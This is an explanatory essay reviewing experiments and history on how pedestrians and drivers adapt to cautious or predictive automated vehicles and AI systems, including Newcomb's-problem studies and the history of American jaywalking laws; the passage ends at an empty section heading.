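Online participants watched an animation of the first few moments of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. They passed more often in their last encounters than in their first (Z = −5.798). If nothing had changed, Z would fall between about −2 and 2 in 95 percent of such experiments. In the simulator, people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got in a fixed time. They got farther in their last encounters than in their first (t(29)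 = −5.952), which shows that the car slowed them less, but not necessarily that they passed it.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) reports online results in which passing became significantly more common on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded in the first place. The researchers suggest that drivers at the roundabout may have felt they already had the right of way. If so, that feeling protected them from the car's influence from the start.

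The t value makes the simulator result look more certain than it is. The 29 degrees of freedom come from 30 comparisons, but only ten people took part, and each supplied three. The increase was still significant in each setting separately. More seriously, nobody drove alongside a car that wasn't trying to slow them down, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting better at the game. The researchers tried to prevent this by having people practise until they reached expert scores, but that practice was on empty roads.

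The 2025 paper adds an experiment with 20 new drivers, who met each version of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The drivers again found ways around the original planner, and adding random noise to the car's movements didn't prevent this. Only a planner that modelled how people learn kept its influence on the drivers.

Another experiment in both papers is closer to a pedestrian's situation. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. With the original planner, the drone always backed off once a person came within a certain distance. The researchers noticed people insisting on going first more often as they gained experience with the drone, perhaps because they had learned when it would back off. The drone spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not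 statistically significant.

In these experiments, the forecast that people would yield was largely self-fulfilling at first but became increasingly wrong. If a company retrained its cars on the later encounters, they would predict less yielding, and that prediction would in turn lead people to yield less.

### What people learn when pushing has a cost

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people can learn to give way if they are penalized for pushing ahead. The 2025 paper cites it as evidence that robots quickly lose their influence over people, but the experiment did not measure whether that influence fades.

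Participants played an online game in which their car and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and earned up to 13 cents a round, losing a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. For 18 participants, the automated car was always cautious and reversed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it. The researchers called it bullying when a participant forced the automated car back, or blocked it until time ran out, even though the automated car had the right of way.

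For another 37 participants, the car drove just as cautiously until the participant bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and blocked the way for 18 seconds, which limited the participant's earnings to at most 2 cents. It then went back to driving cautiously unless the participant bullied it again. In the simplified game the researchers used to design this policy, letting the car go first seems to have cost a driver about 2 cents, while being punished cost at least 8 cents more.

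All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did it again. Of the 31 who bullied the punishing car, 14 stopped after a single round of punishment. One participant wrote that whatever he gained by barging through was "quickly lost in the next round". The car also sounded its horn when bullied and throughout each punishment, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the noise. Participants' comments suggest that the delay mattered more.

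About 15 percent of participants never bullied the car, so they never found out whether it would back off. Similarly, a pedestrian who steps into a crosswalk learns whether the car stops, but one who waits for it to pass can't tell whether it would have stopped for her. Repeated encounters could therefore make bold people bolder without changing cautious people.

A cautious person would need to see about 300 stops in a row to be confident that fewer than 1 percent of cars fail to stop. If she never steps out herself, she can see those stops only when other people step out.

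The same punishment would be hard to use on a street. The car in the game met the same person in the next round and could respond to what he had done. A pedestrian who steps out in front of one robotaxi may never meet that car again, and the next one would have to recognise him to treat him differently. A fleet could more easily teach people to wait by driving more boldly towards everyone, including those who had never pushed ahead.

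### Cutting in front of a Waymo

There is also evidence from real roads, though it concerns drivers. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared the gaps human drivers left when they changed lanes in front of a Waymo with the gaps left in front of nearby human-driven cars. The data came from 25,906 scenes on highways and other main roads in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings made by Waymo's cars.

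| | In front of the Waymo | In front of other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to under 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical cut-in gap was about 2 metres shorter in front of the Waymo than in front of other cars, but the two groups overlap a great deal. If we picked one cut-in at random from each group, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57 percent of the time. Each scene had one Waymo and often many other cars, so the larger number of cut-ins in front of other cars doesn't mean that drivers avoided the Waymo.

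Cut-ins in front of the Waymo happened at higher speeds, so the shorter gaps might have reflected different kinds of road. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gaps were then 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed alone does not explain the difference, though traffic density might explain some of it.

It is harder to tell how dangerous these manoeuvres were. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of other cars. The study takes this as a sign that they expected the Waymo to make room. But a driver going 6.9 km/h faster than the car behind pulls away from it by almost 2 metres every second, unless he then brakes.

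The study also contradicts itself about speed, since it says that the Waymo was at least as fast as the other car in 91.4 percent of cases but that the other car was typically 6.9 km/h faster. Its figures for the smallest distance during each lane change are inconsistent too. Their medians, 12.10 and 13.21 metres, are larger than the gaps at the moment of entry, but the smallest distance in a manoeuvre can't exceed the distance at any moment of it. The result needs checking before anyone relies on its exact size.

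Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps, which could both be true. One is exploitation, in which drivers know that the Waymo won't speed up to keep them out, so they take gaps they wouldn't risk in front of a human driver. The other is recalibration, in which drivers unconsciously come to feel that a shorter gap is safe, and may be right, because the car behind brakes smoothly and reliably.

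The shortage of very small gaps is a little easier to reconcile with recalibration, since drivers who were sure the Waymo would give way might be expected to squeeze into those gaps too. The researchers suggest that such gaps don't last because the Waymo brakes. However, they measured each gap as the other car entered the lane, so braking could explain the shortage only if the Waymo had already started to slow. The Waymo also keeps more distance from the car ahead, which may leave drivers with less need to squeeze in, whatever they expect it to do.

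The study compares two kinds of target over the same period, so it can't show whether drivers had changed. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, so it also predates the company's more recent driving style. Alhuraish and colleagues advise developers to add at least 2 metres to the car's safety margin, to match how drivers behave around it. If the extra room encouraged drivers to cut in more often, the next dataset could justify a still larger margin. This would be the loop in reverse, with engineers rather than automatic retraining making the adjustment.

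### Pedestrians over several encounters

Pedestrians have much more to lose than drivers, so we can't assume they would learn the same thing. In *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, a review for a European research project, Mbelekani and Yang (2023) found no research in which people had been exposed to automated vehicles for years. Existing studies of pedestrians usually lasted one to three sessions, and most were about how people learn to read the lights and displays on the outside of a car. In one simulator study they describe, people understood flashing headlights almost at once but needed a block of 12 trials to understand a slowly pulsing band of light.

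In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022) brought 21 people to a test site for three sessions. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. With experience, they felt safe at closer distances to a car that was yielding and signalled this on a display. They were learning to go rather than to wait, but because the car was in fact yielding, they may only have learned to trust an accurate signal. They also didn't have to cross.

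People sometimes step in front of automated cars even when the cars signal that they won't yield. In *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022) placed 18 people at the edge of a virtual road with an endless stream of automated cars. The cars travelled at 50 km/h, no more than 40 metres apart, and every one signalled that it would not yield. Participants knew the cars had emergency brakes, but were told it was random whether a car would stop. In fact, a car braked whenever someone stepped in front of it.

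Each person did this three times, and a car had to make an emergency stop in all 54 runs. Average time on the sidewalk fell from 25.1 seconds in the first run to 17.9 in the third. People also reported feeling safer and trusting the cars more, although there were four collisions. These results seem to strongly support Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians would take advantage of cautious cars.

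But the experiment gave people no chance to learn that waiting could get them across. They had to reach the other side, and no car would ever let them go first, so everyone eventually had to step out. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people grow bolder after discovering that the cars stop, but not how many would discover this on a real street. Eleven of the 18 participants said that in reality they would wait, while five said they would still cross. One of the more cautious participants pointed out that their life would be at stake.

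In another part of the same experiment, three simulated pedestrians ignored the car's signal and started to cross. Participants then left the sidewalk after 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 14.6 when they were alone. Some may have been relying on the group for protection, since cars stopped for it. Still, the result suggests how a cautious person could learn from bolder ones without taking the first risk.

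Some apparent learning in repeated-exposure experiments may come from the order of the trials. If cars yield more often in the later trials, people will seem to grow more confident even if they have learned nothing. In *Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies*, Alam and Bazilinskyy (2026) gave 50 people the same 40 virtual encounters in one fixed order and another 50 people a different random order each. The two groups felt equally unsafe on average, but they differed in how their understanding of the car's intentions appeared to change over the trials. These differences shrank when the researchers tracked change by how many encounters of the relevant kind each person had already had, rather than by trial number.

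Colley and colleagues' three runs were identical, so a changing mix of encounters can't explain why people sped up. But the runs came at the end of the session, after six other crossings, so people may have sped up partly because they were getting used to the headset and the task. Sagheb and colleagues randomised the order of their settings, which makes their results less open to this objection.

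### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People may treat machines differently even at a first meeting. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play economic games against either an anonymous human or an AI. In their version of chicken, each player got 70 points if both yielded. If only one yielded, that player got 20 and the other got 100. If neither yielded, both got nothing. Each person played once, and each point was worth 2 cents.

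In a game of chicken, 69 percent of people yielded to a human and 56 percent to an AI. Seventy percent expected the AI to yield, about the same as for a human, but they were less willing to yield in return. The evidence from this game is fairly weak, because the researchers used a one-sided test and the result would have fallen just short of significance on the usual two-sided test. When they repeated the game with different descriptions of the AI, more people yielded and the difference between human and AI was smaller.

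The difference was much larger in a game where one player had already trusted the other, who then decided how to respond. Seventy-five percent of people reciprocated a human's trust, but only 34 percent reciprocated an AI's. This choice is more like deciding in traffic whether to take advantage of a robotaxi that has already slowed down.

Players risked little by being aggressive in these games. In the experiments' version of chicken, a player did better by going whenever the chance that the other would yield was above 40 percent. With the payoffs in the previous section, a pedestrian needs that chance to be above 99 percent. People who would take an extra 60 cents from a machine might not risk an injury to save a few seconds. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people feel little courtesy towards machines than that they feel little fear of them.

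Willingness to exploit machines also seems to vary between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, 56 percent of Japanese participants repaid the AI and 66 percent repaid a human. The difference was not statistically significant, though this doesn't rule out a smaller tendency to exploit machines in Japan. Japanese participants who took advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The researchers didn't repeat the game of chicken, so we don't know whether the countries would differ there too. Still, a company could easily be wrong if it assumed that people in Tokyo would treat its cars as people in San Francisco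 do.

The 2021 paper warns that machines treated this way might learn to expect less cooperation and become less cooperative themselves. That makes sense in a game where the best reply to selfishness is more selfishness. But in the game of chicken, the best reply to someone who won't yield is to yield, so a car that got better at predicting pushy pedestrians would yield more often, unless its developers also changed how it responded to them.

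### When the company makes its cars bolder

Waymo changed how its cars respond, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive". The reverse loop would have had the opposite effect, because cars that simply adapted to pushy people would have become more hesitant. The change also differs from the original loop, because a company can choose a bolder style without any data showing that people have started to wait.

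The practical right of way could therefore also shift towards machines through commercial pressure. If people take advantage of cautious cars, the company may decide that its service is too slow and make the cars drive more assertively. People would then learn that pushing ahead works less often, and the forecasts might reflect this only afterwards. The change in driving style is documented, and Cooper and colleagues showed in a game that people can learn to give way when pushing ahead delays them. Whether pedestrians have responded in this way is conjecture.

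A bolder driving style would probably affect hesitant pedestrians most, since a robotaxi still has to stop for anyone who walks into its path. But robotaxis were already driving past Fowler when he hesitated in 2024, before the newspaper's report, so the bolder style may not have created the problem, even if it has made it more common.

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show how people have adapted, because bolder driving that makes pedestrians step back might lead to more close calls without more crashes. The complaints that CNN reviewed don't show this either, since complaints would increase as the fleet grew even if the cars drove as before. To find a trend, researchers would need to know how many pedestrians the cars met and how many of those wanted to cross.

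No published study appears to have measured whether pedestrians now wait more for robotaxis than they did when the cars first arrived. The experiments suggest that people can learn within a few encounters either to wait or to push ahead, depending on what happens when they try to go first.

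## Choosing as one expects to be predicted

In the experiments described so far, people changed their behavior after pushing ahead and seeing the other car back off, brake or block the way. Even without a threat or advice, a forecast might also change what people do. A pedestrian who believes that a car has already predicted she will wait might wait for that reason alone.

The best evidence on whether people choose as they expect to be predicted comes from four online experiments with 1,305 people, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026). The experiments used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a system completes a hidden prediction of a person's choice before the person chooses.

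### Newcomb's problem with small change

A participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Before she chooses, an AI system predicts her choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She knows these rules but not the prediction, and nothing she does now can change what is in Box B.

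| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both pays $1 more in either column, so it is the right choice under causal decision theory, which ranks choices by their effects.

The case for taking only Box B is that people who do so will usually find $3 in it if the AI predicts well, while people who take both will usually find it empty. Evidential decision theory therefore treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability p, she can expect:

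Only Box B: 3p

Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Taking only Box B, or one-boxing, looks better when p is above two thirds. In the usual version, the certain amount is $1,000 and the uncertain one is $1 million, so any accuracy above 50.05 percent is enough, as Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Nozick found that people split almost evenly and that each side thought the other was silly. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb would have taken one box, asking "why fight a God-like being?"

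Neal argues for taking both boxes in any version that someone could build today. His predictor sorts people by facts such as their height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then predicts that each person will choose as their group usually does. A person's choice is a clue to which group she belongs to, but she can't change her group by taking only one box. Neal would take one box only if the predictor simulated people's thoughts so fully that he couldn't tell whether he was the simulation, because his choice might then cause the box to be filled.

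### Giving up a certain dollar

In Study 1, 200 people played once for real money. Half saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor and read that an AI had predicted their choice. The other half read that a random picker wheel had determined what was in Box B. In the AI group, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel group. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 28 percentage points.

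Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 people. Some of those in the AI condition first chatted with a chatbot that asked about their purchases and their attitude to luck. Naito and Shirado had instructed it to make people feel understood and to end by saying that it knew what they would do next. Of the people who chatted, 42 percent one-boxed, as did 45 percent of those who only read that an AI had predicted them. In the random generator condition, 15.3 percent one-boxed, whether or not they had tried out the generator first. Reading that an AI had predicted them therefore seems to have been enough to make people one-box more often.

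People also responded strongly to a fictitious computer predictor in an older experiment. According to Neal, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people in 1992 that a program had predicted their choice and had usually been right about earlier participants, and 65 percent took one box. Shafir and Tversky suspected that some people might do this because they were uncertain what was inside, even if they would take both boxes once they knew. Uncertainty can't be the main explanation for Naito and Shirado's result, because people in the random condition knew just as little about Box B.

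When Naito and Shirado pooled their first two studies, AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, with a 95 percent interval from 2.45 to 4.70. The odds are the number of people who one-box divided by the number who take both. The odds ratio was about 2.0 in Study 1 and 4.3 in Study 2, a larger gap than chance would usually produce, so 3.39 is better read as an average of two different effects than as a precise estimate of one. Most of the gap comes from differences between the random groups, since people one-boxed at similar rates under AI prediction in both studies.

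Naito and Shirado calculate that the AI groups lost between 10.7 and 42.9 percent of earnings, depending on what the AI predicted, compared with people who always take both boxes. But about 18 percent of people in the random groups also gave up the dollar, though neither decision theory gives a reason to do so. Compared with those groups, the loss would be about 7 to 30 percent.

No other team appears to have published a replication.

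### Jobs, data coupons and freelance work

The 303 participants in Study 3 imagined three everyday decisions. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere. They then had to accept or decline an interview with a second company. In another, they could turn down a free data coupon after their phone company had predicted how much data they would use. In the third, they could apply for only the better of two freelance tasks. Each person read one story in which an AI made the prediction, one in which human experts did, and one with no prediction.

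People gave up the extra benefit in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI made the prediction and 36.6 percent when human experts did, so whatever the effect is, it also occurs with human predictors. Some participants explained that they disliked or distrusted the use of AI for such decisions.

In the job story, the comparison between versions with and without a prediction is harder to interpret than in the box experiments. The versions with a prediction revealed that the company made offers only to people it expected not to interview elsewhere, and the version without one left this out. Some people may have declined the interview simply because they had learned what the company wanted. One participant declined to avoid "jeopardizing" the offer, although the story said that the decision was final. Participants also didn't gain or lose money based on their answers.

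### Predictive binding

Naito and Shirado explain these results by predictive binding, their term for people tying their own choice to what they believe the AI has predicted. A person must believe that the AI can foresee what she expects to do, and that she will then act as she expected. If she believes both, only two of the four outcomes seem possible, $3 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so she takes one. If she believes only the first, she may think she can still take both after the AI has foreseen that she would take one.

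There is good evidence that people thought the AI could predict them. In Study 2, participants in the AI groups estimated that it would match their choice 62 or 63 times in 100, although nobody had told them anything about its accuracy. Those in the random groups estimated about 50.

But an accuracy of 62 percent is below the two thirds needed to justify one-boxing. Someone who reasoned evidentially from that figure would expect about $1.86 from taking only Box B and $2.14 from taking both boxes. Some people will have believed the accuracy was higher, and one-boxing could have been reasonable for them. At 80 percent, for example, they would expect $2.40 from Box B alone and $1.60 from both. If this calculation had decided people's choices, we would expect those who one-boxed to have reported higher accuracy than those who took both, but they did not do so to a significant degree.

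The second part of the explanation is meant to fill this gap, but Naito and Shirado inferred it from a statistical model rather than measuring it directly. The model, in which people mix causal and evidential reasoning, fitted only slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone. The mixed model gave an 82.6 percent probability that people assumed more consistency between their expected and actual choices under AI prediction than under the random generator. Naito and Shirado acknowledge that this figure is not decisive.

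One participant's explanation fits predictive binding closely. It said that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the only way to do well was to "commit fully to Box B". Other explanations don't fit at all. Three of the six one-boxers whose reasons the paper prints said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict. They expected it to forecast caution, so they took the riskier option. If they were right about the forecast, Box B was empty and they got nothing. They may have misunderstood the payoffs or cared more about defying the forecast than about the dollar. Six printed answers can't show how common this was, but the 41 to 45 percent includes people who weren't trying to conform.

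The AI in these experiments made no real predictions. In Study 1 it always "predicted" that people would take only Box B, so everyone who gave up the dollar got $3 when they could have had $4. Naito and Shirado suggest that a system with proven accuracy might have a stronger effect, but they haven't tested one.

### Five rounds with a fixed forecast

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted "both" for about half of them and "only Box B" for the rest. Nobody told the participants the forecast was fixed.

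When the AI always predicted "both," the share of people who took both boxes rose from 48.5 percent in the first round to 69.3 percent in the last, so the forecast became more accurate without any change to the system. The forecast "only Box B" was right for about 53 percent of people in the first round and 49 percent in the last, a change that was not statistically significant. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

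Learning from payoffs would explain it just as well. Taking both boxes always paid $1 more. When the AI kept predicting "both", people who took only Box B earned nothing each round, and many of them switched. When it kept predicting "only Box B", they got $3 instead of $4 and had little reason to regret their choice. One-boxing didn't rise in this second group, though it should have if people simply conformed to forecasts.

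Their beliefs support the same reading. Average confidence in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent, but it rose by about one point a round among people for whom the AI always predicted "both" and fell by slightly more among the others. People in the first group one-boxed less even as they came to think the AI more accurate, whereas evidential reasoning would normally lead them to one-box more. They may have noticed that Box B was always empty, and under both theories, someone who knows what is inside should take both boxes.

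The forecast may still have had some lasting influence. In the last round, 30.6 percent of the people the AI always predicted would take both boxes still took only one, twice the 15.3 percent under the random generator in Study 2. However, the people in Study 2 played only once, and Study 4 had no group that played five rounds without an AI. Naito and Shirado left such a group out because a random generator can't make consistent predictions about anyone. Filling the box in advance, without mentioning a prediction, might have worked instead.

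### When people know that the machine is learning

People also change their behaviour when they believe they are training an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which some participants were told that their choices would train one. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who cared only about money would accept any offer.

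*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes the first two experiments, in which each person responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than those who didn't, even if only other people would ever encounter the AI. The sacrifice was small. The bonus was 5 percent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 could cost at most 15 cents.

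The change also lasted. People who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they came back, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour had become a habit.

People's intentions are less clear. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that they may have followed a natural urge to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future. A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), supports him. Treiman, Ho and Kool set up a game in which participants could earn more by teaching the AI to accept unfair offers, but participants still rejected such offers.

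These results bear on the third step of the loop, in which people's waiting enters the data. If pedestrians knew that robotaxis learned from them, some might try to teach the cars to stop by refusing to wait, which would weaken the loop. This is conjecture, because the participants, unlike pedestrians, saw a reminder on every round that they were training an AI and couldn't be injured by refusing an offer.

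### Four reasons for waiting

A pedestrian may wait for a robotaxi to pass out of fear, trust, habit or a feeling that the car has predicted she will wait. The car's recording would look the same in each case, but what would change her behaviour probably depends on her reason for waiting.

| Reason | What she thinks | What should lead her to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | The car might not stop | Seeing that the cars reliably stop |
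| Trust | The car is a good judge of who should go first | Learning that it often judges wrongly |
| Habit | Nothing in particular | Repeated practice at going first |
| Feeling predicted | The car already knows that I will wait | Learning that it makes no forecast about her |

People who trust a car's brakes are more willing to step out. Trust in the car's judgment is different, and it can also turn into something like habit. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task kept making its errors after the AI was removed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that a warning reduced this carry-over, which suggests that it depended at least partly on trust.

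Feeling predicted is the least likely of the four to make people wait at a crosswalk. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, the larger prize was for people the AI expected to give something up, whereas on the street the car stops for people it expects to walk. A pedestrian who treats her own choice as evidence of an accurate forecast should therefore step out, as in Brams's argument about the game of chicken. The car's forecast also isn't final when she decides. She can influence it by ordinary cause and effect, since the car may change its forecast if she leans forward.

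She might still wait in a looser sense, by doing what she thinks the machine predicts she will do. Naito and Shirado's experiments didn't test this in situations where someone could be hurt or where the other side wanted to go first.

The loop's second step occurs if more people wait when the cars slow down less, even if they wait only from fear and don't feel predicted. Habit could make the waiting last longer. A person who waits from fear should start crossing again once she sees that the cars are stopping more readily, but a person who waits from habit may keep waiting because she doesn't look.

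Even so, a small effect of feeling predicted could matter if the rest of the loop worked. Suppose feeling predicted made an extra 5 percent of people wait regardless of how the cars behaved, so that the line in the running example became p(θ) = 0.35 + 0.6θ. Retraining would then settle at 87.5 percent waiting instead of 75 percent, because the cars would slow down less in response to the extra waiting, which would lead still more people to wait.

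But such an effect could shift the right of way towards machines only if people felt more predicted by a robotaxi than by a human driver, who also watches them and guesses what they will do. In Study 3, predictions by human experts had the stronger effect.

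## When a change in who gives way is an erosion

In the running example, retraining raises the share of pedestrians who wait from 30 to 75 percent. We can't tell from the model whether they are worse off. They might have lost a right they valued, or gained a street where everyone moves faster. Three questions help separate an erosion from a harmless change.

1. Did people have a claim to go first? The claim can rest on law or on custom. Someone who starts waiting where she never had priority may be annoyed, but she hasn't lost a right of way.

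2. Would they accept the change if they saw it whole? A person who waits an extra 10 seconds at each of four crossings a day may not mind any single wait, yet object to losing about four hours a year. She may also change her mind again on learning that the same cars injure fewer people.

3. Can they reverse it? New software may not be enough if habits, laws or the layout of the street have changed in the meantime.

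A change in who gives way is an erosion if people had a claim to go first and would have refused to give it up on those terms. It also matters how much harm a mistake would do, since people can reasonably try an arrangement that they can easily undo.

### Streets where the cars always stop

If Millard-Ball is right, pedestrians will come to dominate the street. In Maclean's, he expects that parents might then let their children play on residential streets and that cyclists would take a whole lane instead of riding in the gutter. Passengers would be the ones to lose out, since he suspects automated cars could be much slower in cities than cars are today.

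Passengers in self-driving cars have little claim to go first at a crosswalk, since the law already requires drivers to yield to pedestrians. Cars that always stopped there would give pedestrians back a priority that human drivers had taken from them. Passengers have a better claim against a pedestrian who holds up traffic needlessly, which California forbids even in a crosswalk.

Whether passengers would accept the delay probably depends on what they are riding in. Suppose a vehicle stops for 15 seconds to save a pedestrian a 5-second wait. In a robotaxi with one passenger, the net loss is 10 seconds. In an automated bus with 40 passengers, the passengers lose 600 seconds in total, for a net loss of 595. Most passengers are pedestrians at other times of day, so they might accept the robotaxi's stop as a fair exchange but object to the bus's.

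A change can also be much easier for one side to reverse than for the other. Passengers have powerful ways to reverse this one, including fences, new regulations and a return to human driving, and some of these would leave pedestrians worse off than they are now.

### Waiting that saves everyone time

Giving way can waste both parties' time. Brad Ideas' *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* describes a driver who stops and waves a pedestrian across when the pedestrian would rather the car went first. Each waits for the other until the pedestrian gives up and crosses. The road would have been clear if the first car had kept going, but by the time the pedestrian crosses, other cars may have arrived.

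Say a lone car is 3 seconds from the crosswalk. If it continues, the pedestrian waits 3 seconds and crosses an empty road. If it stops and the two spend 6 seconds working out who should go, both are worse off. A fleet that recognised such situations and kept driving would make people wait more often but shorten their journeys. The pedestrian has a legal claim to go first, but he would probably waive it here. He could take it back at any time as long as the car still stopped when he stepped forward, so it would be odd to call the change an erosion.

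Whether a change is an erosion becomes harder to judge when the average journey gets shorter but some journeys get longer. Suppose a new driving style saves 95 pedestrians 2 seconds each but makes five slow walkers, who need a longer gap in traffic, wait 30 seconds more each. Together the 100 people save 40 seconds, so a company that measured average delay would record an improvement. The five slow walkers have the same legal claim as everyone else and good reason to refuse the change.

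### How walkers lost American streets

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes a real transfer of the right of way from pedestrians to motorists. In the early 1900s, pedestrians had a strong claim to it in both law and custom. Most Americans in 1910, including many motorists, would have agreed that city streets were not for fast driving. The median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour in 1906. Most judges sided with pedestrians, and one in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged "to the city, not to the automobilists".

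Pedestrians first lost priority in practice. People who feared cars kept out of the roadway and taught their children to look both ways, much as pedestrians do in the second step of the loop. But fear alone did not keep everyone out of the road. When cities painted crosswalks, most pedestrians ignored them, and in Kansas City some women hit policemen with their parasols for trying to keep them out of the road.

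The car industry then set out to change what people thought streets were for. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for an ordinance that would have required every car to have a device that shut off its engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. According to Norton, this scare did more than any other event to convince the industry that it had to fight for the car's place in the city.

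One of its tools was the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person who didn't know how to behave in town. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking, and New York City distributed 600,000 of them. At a New York safety parade, a clown played a jaywalker while a Model T bumped into him again and again.

The industry also controlled some of the data. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, used the completed forms to decide who was to blame, and sent the papers its statistics. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, had already said that pedestrians caused most accidents. Within months, a New York traffic magistrate noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. A robotaxi company also holds most of the records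 of its own encounters with pedestrians, though nothing suggests that any company has used them in this way.

Law followed, though other cities already had rules for pedestrians. Hill (2025), in *Walk, don't walk, actually just don't walk*, quotes Norton as saying that Minneapolis and Boston had them by 1910 but hardly enforced them, while Kansas City did enforce its 1912 law. The ordinance that other cities copied took effect in Los Angeles in January 1925. Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don’t Walk* (2025) reports that Paul Hoffman, the city's leading car salesman, commissioned it to sell more cars, and that the city held no referendum. The ordinance confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks and made them obey traffic signals. Police enforced it mostly by blowing whistles at offenders, because the head of the local automobile club had found ridicule more effective than fines.

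The ordinance did leave pedestrians one strong right, which was to stop cars by raising a hand at crossings without a signal. The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody was hurt using this right, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop and so nobody tried. Pedestrians had completely lost the right of way in practice at those crossings, though they still had it by law.

It is harder to say whether Americans would have accepted the change if they had seen its full extent. Some historians think they simply preferred to drive. Norton disagrees, but the Cincinnati vote is some evidence against his view, since the public had a choice and sided with motorists. But the vote followed a one-sided campaign and was about speed, not about who should go first.

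The answer also depends on when people are asked. By 1930, most people agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars, though twenty years earlier they would have said the opposite. People may accept a loss because they have already adapted to it, so a survey of pedestrians' views on robotaxis would be most informative if researchers ran it before habits changed.

California's Freedom to Walk Act, which reversed the jaywalking law after almost a century, took effect on 1 January 2023. Until then, people who crossed outside designated intersections could be fined up to $250, according to the New York Times' *Soon, Jaywalking Will No Longer Be a Crime in CA* (2022). *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) calls the reform partial, because police can still act when someone crossing creates an immediate hazard.

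New York City repealed its jaywalking law in 2025. New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior* reports that police issued only 867 jaywalking summonses in 2024, 93 percent of them to Black or Hispanic people. The council found no clear evidence that pedestrian crashes had increased in Denver or Virginia Beach, which had made similar changes.

Repealing a penalty doesn't narrow a road or make drivers yield. Santos and colleagues link crossing between intersections to wide main roads with few crosswalks, and those roads would cost far more to change than a statute. Walkers had a claim and still haven't fully recovered what they lost, so this was probably an erosion, though there is some doubt about how many of them would have refused the change.

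### Asking pedestrians to be considerate

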